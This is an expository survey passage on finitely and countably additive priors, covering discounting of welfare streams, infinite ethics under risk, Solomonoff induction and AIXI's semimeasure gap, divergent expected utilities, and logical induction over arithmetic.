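Economists study a similar problem with generations in place of people. A stream x₁, x₂, x₃, … lists the welfare of each generation, and time puts the generations in order. The usual solution is to discount. Lauwers (2014), in *The axiomatic approach to the ranking of infinite streams*, sets out a theorem by the economist Tjalling Koopmans, in which five postulates lead to the formula

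(1 − α)[u(x₁) + αu(x₂) + α²u(x₃) + …],

where α is between 0 and 1. The weights add up to 1, so this is expected utility under a countably additive prior on the generations. It has a definite value for every bounded stream, but it treats later generations as less important.

In Lauwers's example, a society can use a forest sustainably, which gives every generation 0.25. Or the first n generations can restrain themselves and get 0.1 each, and the next n can cut at full capacity and get 1 each. The forest is then gone, and all later generations get 0. With u(x) = x and discount factor α, the second plan is worth 0.1 + 0.9αⁿ − α²ⁿ, which reaches about 0.30 when αⁿ is near 0.45. A planner with a discount factor close to 1 will therefore also destroy the forest, but later.

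A fully patient planner gives all generations equal weight. *An Axiomatic Approach to Complete Patience and Time Invariance* (Marinacci 1998) defines a weighting of time periods in the same way as a finitely additive prior. Marinacci first considers a planner who is indifferent to every reordering of a stream of welfare. Reordering can turn a stream in which half the generations have welfare 1 and half have 0 into one in which 999 in every 1,000 have 1, so this planner must value the two equally. With Marinacci's other axioms, the planner values a stream only by the lowest level that welfare keeps approaching, which is 0 in both streams. Marinacci calls this patience naive and instead requires indifference only to reorderings that preserve the long-run share of generations at or above each level of welfare.

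Banach limits are another way to value streams patiently. A Banach limit assigns a number to every bounded stream, subject to these conditions:

- A stream with no negative entries has a value of at least 0, and the constant stream 1, 1, 1, … has value 1.
- The value of a weighted sum of streams is the same weighted sum of their values.
- Deleting the first entry and moving all the others forward one place leaves the value unchanged.

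Every Banach limit is an expectation under a finitely additive prior on the generations. The probability of a set of generations is the value of the stream in which its members have welfare 1 and all other generations have welfare 0. The last condition makes every generation equally probable, so the prior is purely finitely additive. A planner who uses this prior values a stream by the expected welfare of a randomly chosen generation.

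When a stream converges, every Banach limit equals its ordinary limit, but on other streams Banach limits can differ widely. Marinacci describes a stream of two 1s, four 0s, eight 1s, sixteen 0s, and so on. Its running average oscillates, approaching 1/3 at the low points and 2/3 at the high points. Banach limits can give it any value from 0 to 1, because it contains arbitrarily long runs of both 0s and 1s. Marinacci's planner considers every weighting that agrees with natural density wherever it exists and takes the lowest value, which is 0 for this stream. The usual criterion, which takes the lowest level that the running average keeps approaching, gives 1/3.

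Under complete patience, the welfare of any finite number of generations also does not matter, so a planner could sacrifice the next thousand generations for an arbitrarily small permanent gain. The economist Graciela Chichilnisky proposed a compromise, which Lauwers describes as a weighted average of the discounted rule and a rule that depends only on a stream's behaviour in the limit. This protects both the present and the distant future.

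When the limit part is a Banach limit, this compromise has the same structure as a prior with a countably additive and a purely finitely additive part. The theorem of Schervish and colleagues therefore applies, and the earlier example with Liu's mixture carries over to generations. Suppose a welfare stream gives 1 to every generation whose number is above 20 and not a multiple of 20, and 0 to the rest. A planner who weights generations by the mixture prefers this stream to 0.1 for everyone, but within each cell of the earlier partition prefers 0.1 for everyone.

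A planner could instead rank streams without using a prior. The ranking should compare any two streams, place a stream higher whenever some generation gains and none loses, and treat streams as equally good when they differ only in that two generations have swapped welfare levels. Such rankings exist if one assumes the Axiom of Choice, but Lauwers and William Zame showed that nobody can construct one explicitly. *Ordering infinite utility streams comes at the cost of a non-Ramsey set* (Lauwers 2009) derives from any such ranking the same kind of two-class sorting of infinite sets that makes a uniform prior impossible to construct. A planner who wants equal treatment and a usable rule therefore has to leave some pairs of streams unranked or ignore some improvements.

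### Gambles over infinite worlds

Real choices involve uncertainty, and Wilkinson (2020), in *Infinite aggregation and risk*, shows that this creates a further conflict. Arntzenius, Bostrom and Meacham had each proposed computing expected welfare separately for each person (or other location of value) and then comparing the results as if they were worlds. Wilkinson tests this method with a new energy source that brings large temporary benefits but causes pollution that never quite disappears. The table shows how its three most probable outcomes change people's welfare, and the expected change over all outcomes:

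| Probability | Person 1 | Persons 2–3 | Persons 4–7 | Persons 8–15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 2 | −1/2 | −1/4 | −1/8 |
| 1/4 | 0 | 2 | −1/4 | −1/8 |
| 1/8 | 0 | 0 | 2 | −1/8 |
| Expected change | 1 | 1/4 | 1/16 | 1/64 |

Each group is twice as large as the one before, and the harm per person is half as great, so every group that suffers from pollution loses 1 in total. In every outcome, infinitely many groups suffer and only one benefits, so the total loss is infinite. But everyone's expected welfare rises, and these expected gains add up to 2. The method of Arntzenius, Bostrom and Meacham therefore favours using the energy source, although it is certain to make the world worse.

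As in the puzzle of the two lottery tickets, the result depends on whether one adds up a table by rows or by columns. Setting a maximum prize removed the conflict in that puzzle. Here, each individual's welfare already changes by at most 2, but the number of people affected is unbounded.

Wilkinson rejects the method because a decision theory should help people bring about what they ultimately care about, and using the energy source is certain to defeat that aim. Wilkinson also argues that the ranking of gambles should depend on the ranking of outcomes, but moving the benefits in each outcome to other people can reverse the method's verdict on a gamble even when each outcome stays equally good. These are strong arguments for someone who cares about the total. But rejecting the energy source is worse, in expectation, for every person, and Wilkinson acknowledges that some people will find this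 harder to accept.

Wilkinson proposes instead taking one world as a baseline, adding up how much each outcome differs from it, and only then averaging over the outcomes. Suppose one option gives everyone 1 for certain. The other gives three people 2 each with probability 1/2, and otherwise gives two of them 0 and the third 1. Everyone else gets 1 either way. Compared with the worst outcome, the certain option is better by 2. The gamble is better by 5 or 0, an average of 2.5, so it is the better option. Every outcome of the energy source is infinitely worse than doing nothing, so the method rules it out. A stronger version can also handle many cases with infinite differences between worlds, but it still needs a ranking of the worlds.

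### What remains decidable

Tarsney and Wilkinson start from a principle that almost all proposals for ranking infinite worlds satisfy. To compare two worlds, one adds up the differences in value at each location. The principle applies only if every order of addition gives the same sum, which may be positive or negative infinity. For example, rescuing five people instead of one makes a difference to six people and is better by four lives, however many others exist. A similar principle for gambles lets an agent ignore everyone whose prospects are the same under both options.

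This is enough to avoid paralysis in many ordinary choices. Signals cannot travel faster than light, and the universe is heading towards a state in which life as we know it cannot survive, so human actions may affect only finitely many people. Some cosmological models imply that, after that point, random fluctuations will go on producing conscious minds forever. Present actions may influence which minds appear, but nobody can predict how, so the probability that any given mind appears is the same whatever one does.

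The difficulty returns when an action predictably affects infinitely many people. For example, humanity's descendants might create new universes or run infinitely many simulated minds. Tarsney and Wilkinson consider an action that makes an infinite future population more likely to have welfare levels 2, 6, 2, 6, … rather than 3, 4, 3, 4, …. Pairing neighbours makes the first distribution look better, with an average of 4 against 3.5. Grouping each person who has 6 with four people who have 2 makes it look worse, with an average of 2.8 in every group against 3.2 for the same people under the second distribution. The principle applies only when order makes no difference, so it does not rank the two distributions.

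One could force a verdict by choosing a free ultrafilter and always favouring the sets of people that count as large under it. Tarsney and Wilkinson doubt that anything could give one ultrafilter this moral authority over all the others. They also cite Amanda Askell, who argues in *Pareto Principles in Infinite Ethics* (2018) that the ranking of infinite worlds must respect improvements for people. This requirement, combined with two other axioms and the assumption that populations can be permuted, implies that many worlds are incomparable. Tarsney and Wilkinson still hope that the correct theory will not make incomparability widespread in real choices, but they concede that nobody has identified it yet.

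Their reassurance about ordinary choices also depends on causal decision theory. If an agent's choice counts as the choice of every similar agent in an infinite universe, as *A system of infinite ethics* requires, then rescuing five people instead of one means infinitely many people live and infinitely many die. One can group five survivors with each victim, or five victims with each survivor, so the principle no longer favours saving the five.

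## A universal prior over computable hypotheses

One suggested repair for *A system of infinite ethics* was to give simpler descriptions more weight. Ray Solomonoff had applied the same idea to hypotheses in 1964, and his prior is now the standard model of an ideal learner that considers infinitely many hypotheses. The prior is countably additive, apart from one irregularity whose meaning researchers dispute.

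### Programs as hypotheses

The learner sees 0s and 1s one at a time and predicts the next. In the simplest version that Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, describes, a hypothesis μ is a computer program that calculates, for every finite string x, the probability μ(x) that the sequence begins with x. Each program is a finite text, so the programs form a list μ₁, μ₂, μ₃, …. The learner gives hypothesis i a positive weight wᵢ, and the weights add up to at most 1. Its prior probability that the sequence begins with x is the mixture

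ξ(x) = w₁μ₁(x) + w₂μ₂(x) + w₃μ₃(x) + …

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) gives the usual choice of weights, wᵢ = 2^(−K(i)), where K(i) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the number i, the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs it. These weights add up to at most 1 if no program is the beginning of another. When each bit is chosen by tossing a fair coin, a particular program of n bits comes up with probability 2^(−n). At most one program can come up, so the probabilities of all the programs cannot total more than 1.

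Suppose that "every bit is 1" has weight 2⁻¹⁰ and "each bit is a fair coin toss" has weight 2⁻³. After seven 1s in a row the two hypotheses are equally probable, and after seventeen the first is 1,024 times as probable as the second.

The learner predicts almost as well as any hypothesis on its list. Since no term of the mixture is negative, ξ(x) is always at least wᵢμᵢ(x). If a predictor's total loss is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the observed sequence, the learner's total loss exceeds that of hypothesis i by at most −log₂ wᵢ. For a hypothesis of weight 2⁻¹⁰, this bound is 10 bits, however long the sequence is.

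### Why no conclusion is foregone

Suppose for now that every program on the list goes on predicting forever, and that the weights add up to exactly 1. (If they add up to less, the learner can divide each by the total.) For mutually exclusive events A₁, A₂, …, the probability that one of them occurs is

Σᵢ wᵢ[μᵢ(A₁) + μᵢ(A₂) + …] = Σᵢ wᵢμᵢ(A₁) + Σᵢ wᵢμᵢ(A₂) + …

The left side uses the countable additivity of each hypothesis. The right side adds the same terms in a different order, which cannot change the total because no term is negative. The mixture is therefore countably additive, so it has no purely finitely additive part.

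The learner sees only finite records of 0s and 1s, of which there are countably many, so the p/q bound on misleading evidence applies.

### The missing probability

No algorithm can produce the list that this argument assumes. If one could, the learner's predictions would be computable, and a short program could compute them and always print a bit to which the learner gives a probability of at most 1/2. The learner would never learn to predict the resulting sequence, even though it is computable. Sterkenburg traces this objection to the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who used it in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic.

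Solomonoff's prior therefore also includes programs that get stuck and stop producing output. A computer can list all the programs, and by running more of them for longer it can approximate the probability of any string from below. Predictions are harder to approximate. Each is a ratio of two such probabilities, so its approximations can move up or down, and nobody can tell how close they are.

When these programs are included, the probabilities of a string's extensions can add up to less than the probability of the string itself. Campbell gives an example in *The Semimeasure Property of Algorithmic Probability*, where the string 010 has probability 0.6, 0100 has 0.3 and 0101 has 0.1. The remaining 0.2 comes from programs that print only 010. A function that allows this shortfall is called a semimeasure.

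Given 010, the next bit is 0 with probability 0.3/0.6 = 1/2 and 1 with probability 0.1/0.6 = 1/6. Suppose an agent is certain that another bit is coming and uses these numbers as betting prices. It will sell one ticket that pays $1 if the bit is 0 and another that pays $1 if the bit is 1, collecting 67 cents in total and paying out $1. Two bets are enough to guarantee this agent a loss, where Gabriel needed infinitely many, because its prices violate even finite additivity. Whether the learner has this fault depends on what the missing 1/3 of the probability means.

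**The sequence ends.** Campbell takes the missing third as the probability that no more bits will come. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) proves that this works for any semimeasure that gives the empty string probability 1: exactly one countably additive probability on the finite and infinite sequences together matches it. *Solomonoff Induction Violates Nicod's Criterion* (2015) defines a semimeasure this way. On this reading, additivity holds in full, and so does the p/q bound, provided that "the sequence has ended" counts as a possible result. Sterkenburg objects that if a binary sequence can encode anything, it should be able to encode its own ending.

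AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal agent, chooses actions to maximize expected reward under a version of Solomonoff's prior. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) interprets the missing probability as AIXI's chance of dying, after which it perceives nothing. The paper adds a "death" percept that has the missing probability, carries reward 0 and repeats forever. The result is an ordinary probability measure, and the agent values every policy exactly as before.

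They also prove that AIXI grows more confident that its environment is safe for as long as it survives, even if the environment is dangerous. This conclusion looks foregone only if we ignore the possibility of death. Suppose an agent has credence 1/2 that its environment is safe, and otherwise expects to die with probability 1/2 at each step. If it survives one step, its credence in safety rises to 2/3. But it survives with probability only 3/4, and death would mean the environment was dangerous, so its expected credence in safety is 3/4 × 2/3 + 1/4 × 0 = 1/2, the same as before. The prior is conglomerable as long as death is one of the cells of the partition. If the agent omitted death from the possible results, every remaining result would make it more confident of safety.

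Adding the same amount to every reward normally makes no difference to what an agent does, but it can on the death reading, because the reward for death stays fixed at 0. Martin and colleagues show that an agent that knows its environment avoids certain death if rewards run from 0 to 1, and seeks it if all rewards are negative. The blog post *I “invented” semimeasure theory and all I got was imprecise probability theory* gives reasons to doubt that the missing probability has much to do with death. Programs tend to stop after simple strings, which need not describe anything dangerous, and AIXI could expect the destruction of its hardware without expecting its percepts to end.

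**The agent is ignorant.** Wyeth and Hutter find it just as natural to say that a program that stops has only failed to make a prediction. The semimeasure then represents a set of probability measures, each dividing the missing probability differently among the possible continuations. In Campbell's example, the probability that the next bit is 0 can be anything from 1/2 to 5/6, and the probability of 1 is the remainder.

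Each measure in the set is countably additive, but the agent's lowest probabilities, 1/2 and 1/6, add up to only 2/3. If the agent values each option by its worst expectation over the set, these values do not add up either, but this need not expose it to the two-ticket loss. It would buy a ticket on 0 for up to 1/2 but sell one only for 5/6 or more, and it would sell a ticket on 1 only for 1/2 or more.

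If the possible rewards are non-negative and include 0, the worst continuation is an endless run of 0s, so this agent assigns the same values as one that expects to die. The two readings can assign different values when rewards are negative. Wyeth and Hutter concede that ignorance alone does not justify assuming the worst.

Solomonoff preferred to remove the gap by normalization, which distributes the missing probability in proportion to the remaining predictions. In the example, 0 gets 3/4 and 1 gets 1/4. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) describes an alternative that discards every program without infinite output and then rescales the rest. Both methods restore countable additivity, but neither uses evidence about what the stopped programs would have predicted. Campbell adds that the normalized prior is not guaranteed to learn a process that can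 stop.

### An agent that is half uniform

The fault behind foregone conclusions is different, and a learner acquires it by treating infinitely many hypotheses alike. Suppose a device prints a row of 1s and then a 0, and the agent wants to know where the 0 will come. It thinks the device is equally likely to belong to either of two families:

- In the weighted family, the 0 comes at place n with probability 1/2ⁿ.
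- In the uniform family, every place is equally likely, so each has probability 0.

The weighted family assigns probability 1/1,024 to an opening run of ten 1s, and the uniform family assigns it probability 1. After seeing the run, the agent's credence in the uniform family has risen to 0.999. If the next bit is 0, then the 0 is in place 11, which has positive probability in the weighted family but probability 0 in the uniform one, so that credence drops to 0.

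The same happens wherever the 0 comes, and the agent is certain that it will come. This is Dubins's example spread out over time. The agent can't predict which way any single bit will move its credence, because each bit has only two possible values. The failure appears only over the whole run, whose length has no limit.

Any evidence that leaves only finitely many places open eliminates the uniform family if it has positive probability in the weighted one. Some evidence that leaves infinitely many places open does too. For example, learning only that the place is a prime number eliminates the uniform family, because the primes have probability 0 under a uniform prior that agrees with natural density. But learning that the place is even raises the agent's credence in the uniform family from 1/2 to 3/5, because this evidence has probability 1/2 in the uniform family and 1/3 in the weighted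 one.

The problem disappears if the agent replaces the uniform family with one whose weights fall slowly, such as 1/(n(n + 1)). A 0 at place 1 is then neutral, a 0 at places 2 to 4 favours the original weighted family, and a 0 at any later place favours the slow one. If the 0 is at place 10, the agent's credence in the slow family is about 0.90. Solomonoff's prior includes both families, because a program can calculate either set of probabilities.

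The universal prior cannot include the uniform family as described. That family gives probability 1 to every finite row of 1s, as the hypothesis "1s forever" does. A countably additive learner with those probabilities must be certain that the 0 will never come, but the half-uniform agent is certain that it will.

### What the weights cost

De Finetti's complaint that countable additivity concentrates credence on finitely many possibilities applies to the universal prior too. *Countable Additivity and the de Finetti Lottery* (Bartha 2004) reports the philosopher Kevin Kelly's version, which concerns scientific laws. Suppose a learner has seen only 1s and thinks a 0 may come one day. Under countable additivity, there must be some date such that the learner is 99% sure the first 0 will come by then, given that one ever comes. The learner must therefore consider a counterexample to the law "every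 digit is 1" far more likely before that date than in all the time afterwards, although nothing in the evidence singles the date out.

The learner favours different hypotheses depending on its universal machine, the programming language used to measure simplicity. We can modify a universal machine to favour any hypothesis we like. The new machine runs a program for that hypothesis if its input begins with 1, and passes the rest of the input to the old machine if it begins with 0. The hypothesis then has a weight of at least 1/2. Requiring a thousand 0s instead of one divides the weight of every program run on the old machine by 2¹⁰⁰⁰.

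Sterkenburg points out that choosing a universal machine amounts to choosing the prior's weights. The usual defence is that any two universal machines can simulate each other, so their measures of complexity differ by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. Any computable predictor counts as an approximation to Solomonoff's prior for some choice of machine, so the advice to approximate the prior gives little guidance on how to learn from limited data.

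For a learner that only predicts, a factor of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ adds at most 1,000 bits to its total loss. This bound does not protect an agent that acts. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that an unlucky or adversarial choice of machine can make AIXI misbehave drastically. This is partly because an agent may never test its beliefs. In an example from Martin and colleagues, AIXI never jumps off a cliff that it expects to be fatal, so it never finds out whether the fall would kill it. If its machine gives enough weight to the hypothesis that some harmless action is fatal, AIXI will avoid that action too and never learn that it is harmless.

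### Expected utility under a universal prior

Countable additivity also does not guarantee that the learner can compare its options. If utilities are unbounded, the universal prior does not fall fast enough as stakes grow to keep expected utilities finite, because very large numbers can have short descriptions. For example, if extending a tower of exponents from 10^10 to 10^(10^10) adds 10 bits to a program, the prior falls by a factor of about 1,000 while the number gains about ten billion digits.

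De Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, turned this into a theorem. An agent faces an unknown function from whole numbers to whole numbers and has tried finitely many inputs. It gives positive probability to every computable function that fits the results, and these probabilities never fall below some positive computable bound. The universal weights satisfy this condition, although they are not computable themselves. If the agent's utility is a computable, unbounded function of the output, the expected utility of every untried input fails to converge. The proof has three steps:

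1. Run the first n programs on the untried input, and let B(n) be the largest output among those that halt. No computable function stays above B(n) from some point on. This is the idea behind the "busy beaver" numbers, which grow too fast for any program to calculate.
2. Convert each of these programs into a hypothesis that fits all the data so far and, on the untried input, gives an output whose utility is at least as large in size as the program's own output. The conversion is mechanical, so there is a computable limit on how improbable the new hypothesis can be.
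3. B(n) exceeds the inverse of that limit infinitely often. Infinitely many hypotheses therefore have a utility whose size, multiplied by their probability, is at least 1, and a sum with infinitely many such terms cannot converge.

In *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (2009), de Blanc extends the result to agents that interact with their environment repeatedly. If utility depends on what the agent perceives and has no computable upper limit, the expected utility of every policy is infinite or undefined. If utility has no lower limit either, the expected utility of every policy is undefined. The theorem holds after any finite history, so learning does not remove the problem. The agent's credences are still conglomerable in every countable partition, but its expected utilities may depend on the order in which it sums their terms, as with the two lottery tickets.

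De Blanc lists several ways to avoid this result. The agent could consider fewer hypotheses, but then its prior would no longer be universal. It could have a utility function that no program can calculate, such as the Kolmogorov complexity of everything it perceives, which is unbounded but has a finite expectation, though this is hardly a plausible account of what anyone values. It could care about something other than its own perceptions. The theorem would then not apply, but expectations may still diverge. De Blanc considers a bounded utility function the simplest solution.

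Wyeth and Hutter take this last route indirectly in their generalization of AIXI. They prove that a best policy exists for any utility function that is continuous in the way discounted rewards are. When an agent has finitely many possible actions and percepts at each step, every continuous utility function is bounded. So their result excludes, for example, an agent that values a history by the number of good days before the first bad one and gives a finite value to a history with no bad days.

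## An agent that assigns probabilities to statements of arithmetic

The learner in Solomonoff's model does not know which program produces its data, but the model assumes the learner knows what every program would output. Real agents are often uncertain about that too. Someone who has not done the calculation might have credence 1/10 that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) explain in *Logical Induction* that ordinary probability theory does not allow this uncertainty. If the digit is a 7, that fact follows from the axioms of arithmetic, so an agent that obeys probability theory must be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2.

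An agent with credences about arithmetic must know every arithmetical truth to satisfy the counterpart of countable additivity. An algorithm can approximate an agent that gives up this condition, but such an agent faces a version of Dubins's example.

### The Gaifman condition

Suppose an agent assigns a probability to every sentence in the language of arithmetic. This language has names for 0, 1, 2 and so on, symbols for addition and multiplication, and the expressions "not", "and", "or", "some number" and "every number". The probabilities are finitely additive, where two sentences count as mutually exclusive if the axioms imply that they are not both true.

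The language cannot express countable additivity directly, because every sentence is finite and an endless "or" is not allowed. But "some number has F" does the work of "F(0) or F(1) or F(2) or …". The logician Haim Gaifman proposed in 1964 that it should have the matching probability:

P(some number has F) = the limit, as n grows, of P(F(0) or F(1) or … or F(n)).

This is the Gaifman condition, which is linked to countable additivity. The sentences "the first number with F is 0", "the first number with F is 1", and so on are mutually exclusive, so by finite additivity the probability on the right is the sum of the first n + 1 of their probabilities. The condition therefore makes the probability of "some number has F" equal to the sum of the whole series.

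An agent that violates the condition can be certain of F(0), F(1), F(2) and so on, and still give positive probability to "some number lacks F". Peano arithmetic, the standard list of axioms for the natural numbers, provides an example. Let F(n) be the claim that n does not encode a proof of "0 = 1" from these axioms. A finite calculation settles this for any given number, so if the axioms are consistent, they prove F(0), F(1), F(2) and so on. But they do not prove that every number has F, because that would amount to proving their own consistency, which Kurt Gödel showed they cannot do.

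An agent that is certain of everything the axioms prove can therefore have credence 0.01 that some number encodes a proof of "0 = 1". Conditional on there being such a number, the agent gives probability 0 to each n being the first, as in a fair lottery over the natural numbers.

### Non-standard numbers

These credences are consistent because the axioms do not fully determine what the numbers are. We can add a new name c to the language, together with the sentences c > 0, c > 1, c > 2 and so on. Any finite selection of these sentences is true of the ordinary numbers if c is large enough. By the compactness theorem, a list of sentences has an interpretation that makes them all true if every finite part of the list has one. So in some interpretation all the axioms hold and c is greater than every ordinary number. Logicians call such a c a non-standard number.

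In the same way, some interpretation of the axioms contains a number that encodes a "proof" of "0 = 1". That number must be non-standard, because for each standard number, the axioms prove that it does not encode such a proof.

The possibilities for this agent are complete theories. Each is a consistent set of sentences that contains the axioms and, for every sentence, either the sentence or its negation. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) prove in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* that every finitely additive prior on the sentences corresponds to a countably additive prior on these theories. Suppose that each sentence in a sequence implies the one before, and that no complete theory contains them all. By compactness, finitely many of them contradict the axioms, so from some point on every sentence has probability 0. Countable additivity follows, because a finitely additive prior is countably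 additive exactly when the probabilities in every such sequence tend to 0.

So the agent's prior on complete theories has no purely finitely additive part. The missing 0.01 belongs to theories in which the first number without F is non-standard. Whether the probabilities add up depends on which possibilities one counts, as with the gap in Solomonoff's prior.

The Gaifman condition is an additional requirement on priors. Hutter, Ng and colleagues (2012) prove in *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* that a prior satisfies the condition exactly when it gives probability 0 to the class of interpretations in which some claim of the form "something has F" is true but nothing that has F has a name in the language.

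### Certainty about every arithmetical truth

Mercier and colleagues start from two demands that the philosopher Hilary Putnam made of a theory of inductive reasoning. The theory's language should be rich enough to express scientific hypotheses, and its probabilities should be accessible, ideally computable. Their main theorem shows that the Gaifman condition makes the two demands incompatible.

Suppose a prior gives probability 1 to everything that Peano arithmetic proves, and satisfies both finite additivity and the Gaifman condition. Then it gives probability 1 to every sentence that is true of the standard numbers and 0 to every false one. (The paper prints the additivity condition with a product in place of the sum, but the proof uses the sum.) The proof works up from simple sentences to complex ones:

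1. Take a sentence "some number has F", where a finite calculation settles whether any given number has F. If the sentence is true, some n has F, and Peano arithmetic proves F(n) by doing the calculation, so the sentence has probability 1. If it is false, Peano arithmetic refutes F(0), F(1) and so on. Then "one of the first n numbers has F" has probability 0 for every n, and by the Gaifman condition so does "some number has F".
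2. If the prior gives a sentence the right value, it also gives its negation the right value, because P(not-A) = 1 − P(A). This covers generalizations such as Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes.
3. Now take "some number has G", where the prior already gives the right values to G(0), G(1) and so on. If some G(n) is true, it has probability 1, and so does the sentence. If they are all false, every finite "or" of them has probability 0, and by the Gaifman condition so does the sentence.
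4. Every sentence of arithmetic is equivalent to one that puts finitely many uses of "some number" and "every number" in front of a condition that a calculation can settle. Repeating steps 2 and 3 therefore reaches every sentence.

An agent with such a prior has no uncertainty about arithmetic. It is certain that Peano arithmetic is consistent, and it knows whether Goldbach's conjecture is true.

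No algorithm can compute this prior. Sentences can be numbered, so a formula of arithmetic can define a set of sentences by defining the set of their numbers. Alfred Tarski proved that no formula defines the set of true sentences of arithmetic. The prior gives probability 1 to exactly the true sentences, so a formula that defined its values would yield a definition of truth. The prior is therefore not arithmetically definable. An algorithm can't even approach it by endlessly revising its guesses, because arithmetic can define any function that can be approached that way.

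Gaifman and Snir (1982) had reached the same conclusion in *Probabilities Over Rich Languages, Testing and Randomness*, but from a stronger assumption. In their framework, all possible worlds share the standard numbers and differ only in empirical facts, such as which coin tosses land heads, so certainty about arithmetic is built in. Mercier and colleagues show that this assumption implies the Gaifman condition, and that the condition leads to this certainty even without the assumption.

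Gaifman and Snir called a prior definable if arithmetic can define its values for simple empirical sentences, such as "toss 13 lands heads", since those values determine all the others. This is reasonable for a statistician who treats mathematics as background. But Mercier and colleagues object that these sentences contain no arithmetic beyond the names of numbers, so the definition does not help an agent that must reason about arithmetic itself.

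An agent that gives up the Gaifman condition can have a definable prior. Mercier and colleagues describe a procedure that goes through all sentences in order and accepts each one unless Peano arithmetic and the sentences already accepted refute it, in which case it accepts the negation. The prior gives accepted sentences probability 1 and the rest 0. A mixture of several such priors, each starting from different empirical assumptions, can learn from evidence. An algorithm can approach the values of each such prior by accepting sentences provisionally and revising its choices whenever it finds a refutation. Each prior is therefore computable in the limit, although nobody can tell at any stage how many revisions remain.

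One cannot do better than this, because no prior of this kind is computable. If one were, an algorithm could go through the sentences and choose either the sentence or its negation each time, keeping the joint probability of its choices positive. The result would be a complete and consistent theory that contains Peano arithmetic, and Gödel's first incompleteness theorem implies that no algorithm can list one. Mercier and colleagues conclude that such priors are useless to finite beings, for whom "a miss here is as good as a mile". Their conclusion is fair for the prior they construct, but some algorithms also come with guarantees about their intermediate guesses.

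### Logical induction

Garrabrant and colleagues, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describe an algorithm that assigns probabilities to sentences of arithmetic and treats them as market prices. Each day it sets a price between $0 and $1 for every sentence, and it will buy or sell shares at that price. A share pays $1 if the sentence is true. Meanwhile, a slow deductive process outputs the theorems of Peano arithmetic one after another.

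The traders in this market are computer programs. Each must compute its orders for day n in time polynomial in n, and the orders must vary continuously with the prices, which matters for sentences about the prices themselves. A trader's cash and shares have a value under each assignment of truth values consistent with the theorems published so far. The trader exploits the market if, over time, these values are bounded below but not above. A logical inductor is a market that no such trader exploits.

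For example, suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stayed at 50 cents forever. A trader that bought one share a day could lose only what it spent before the theorem appeared. From then on, every share would certainly be worth $1, and the trader's profit would grow by 50 cents a day without end.

The algorithm avoids exploitation by combining the traders into a single large one, which includes more of them each day. It then looks for prices at which this combined trader does not trade. Such prices exist because the combined trader's trades vary continuously with prices, so between a price at which it buys and one at which it sells, there is a price at which it does neither.

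Some of the guarantees concern prices at finite times. If a sequence of theorems is easy to write down but hard to prove, the price of the nth theorem on day n tends to $1, even if its proof will not appear until much later. If no efficient trader can predict the digits of π, the price of "the nth digit is a 7" on day n tends to 10 cents.

The price of each sentence is also guaranteed to converge, because a trader could profit forever from a price that kept rising above 60 cents and falling below 40. The limiting prices are coherent: every theorem has price 1, and the price of a disjunction of two incompatible sentences is the sum of their prices. Otherwise, a trader could wait until the prices had nearly settled and then profit from the discrepancy every day.

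De Finetti's standard rules out any sure loss, however small, but the logical induction criterion rules out only unbounded profits, so a logical inductor's prices can be badly wrong on a single day. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor is still a logical inductor if all its prices on day 23 are set to 0. On that day, a trader could get 100 shares of "1 + 1 = 2" for nothing and be certain to gain $100.

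### Why the limit violates the Gaifman condition

The theorem of Mercier and colleagues implies that the limiting prices violate the Gaifman condition. The daily prices are computable, so a formula of arithmetic can define their limits: for every margin of error, there is a day after which the price stays within that margin of the limit. The limiting prior is therefore definable. It gives probability 1 to every theorem and is finitely additive, so if it also satisfied the Gaifman condition, it would define arithmetical truth.

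Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that the limiting price of a sentence is positive unless the axioms refute it, which shows where the violation occurs. Suppose the price of some unrefuted sentence tended to 0. A trader could buy one share when the price fell below 50 cents, another when it fell below 25 cents, and so on. It would never spend more than $1, but every share pays out in some consistent assignment of truth values, so the trader's possible profit would have no limit.

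The sentence "some number encodes a proof of 0 = 1" therefore has a positive probability in the limit, although for each n the probability of "n encodes such a proof" tends to 0. Likewise, if a generalization is true but Peano arithmetic cannot prove it, a logical inductor never becomes certain of it, however many instances it checks. The remaining doubt can be tiny, because Garrabrant and colleagues show only that it is at least some positive constant times 2⁻ᵏ, where k is roughly the number of bits needed to describe the sentence.

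### Dubins's example with a bell

In Dubins's example, any number on a screen makes the agent certain that a hidden coin landed heads. Garrabrant and colleagues do not discuss it, but one can derive a version from their theorems. Suppose a bell will ring, and let c be the number of the minute in which it first rings. Let H be some hypothesis about the bell. Add c and H to the language as new symbols, and add these axioms to Peano arithmetic:

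if c = 0, then H; if c = 1, then H; if c = 2, then H; …

If H is false, then the bell first rings at no standard time. For a logical inductor over this theory, the derivation has four steps:

1. The axioms do not refute not-H. Any finite number of them allow it as long as c is large enough, so by compactness all of them together allow it, with c non-standard.
2. The axioms do not refute H either, or "c = n" for any particular n.
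3. An unrefuted sentence has a positive limiting price. The agent's credence in H is therefore strictly between 0 and 1, and its credence in "c = n" is positive for every n.
4. Since "c = n" implies H, P(H | c = n) = 1 for every n.

The agent is certain that the bell rings at some number but is unsure about H. Learning the number would make it certain of H, whichever standard number it was. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that conditioning a logical inductor on a sentence gives a logical inductor for the theory with that sentence added. So after the agent learns "c = 5", its theory proves H, and the price of H tends to $1.

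Suppose the agent's credence in H is 1/2. Its credences in the statements c = 0, c = 1, c = 2 and so on then add up to at most 1/2, because the statements are mutually exclusive and each implies H. The rest of its credence is on c being non-standard. If we count "c is non-standard" as another cell of the partition, the agent's credences are conglomerable, but a real bell never rings at a non-standard time.

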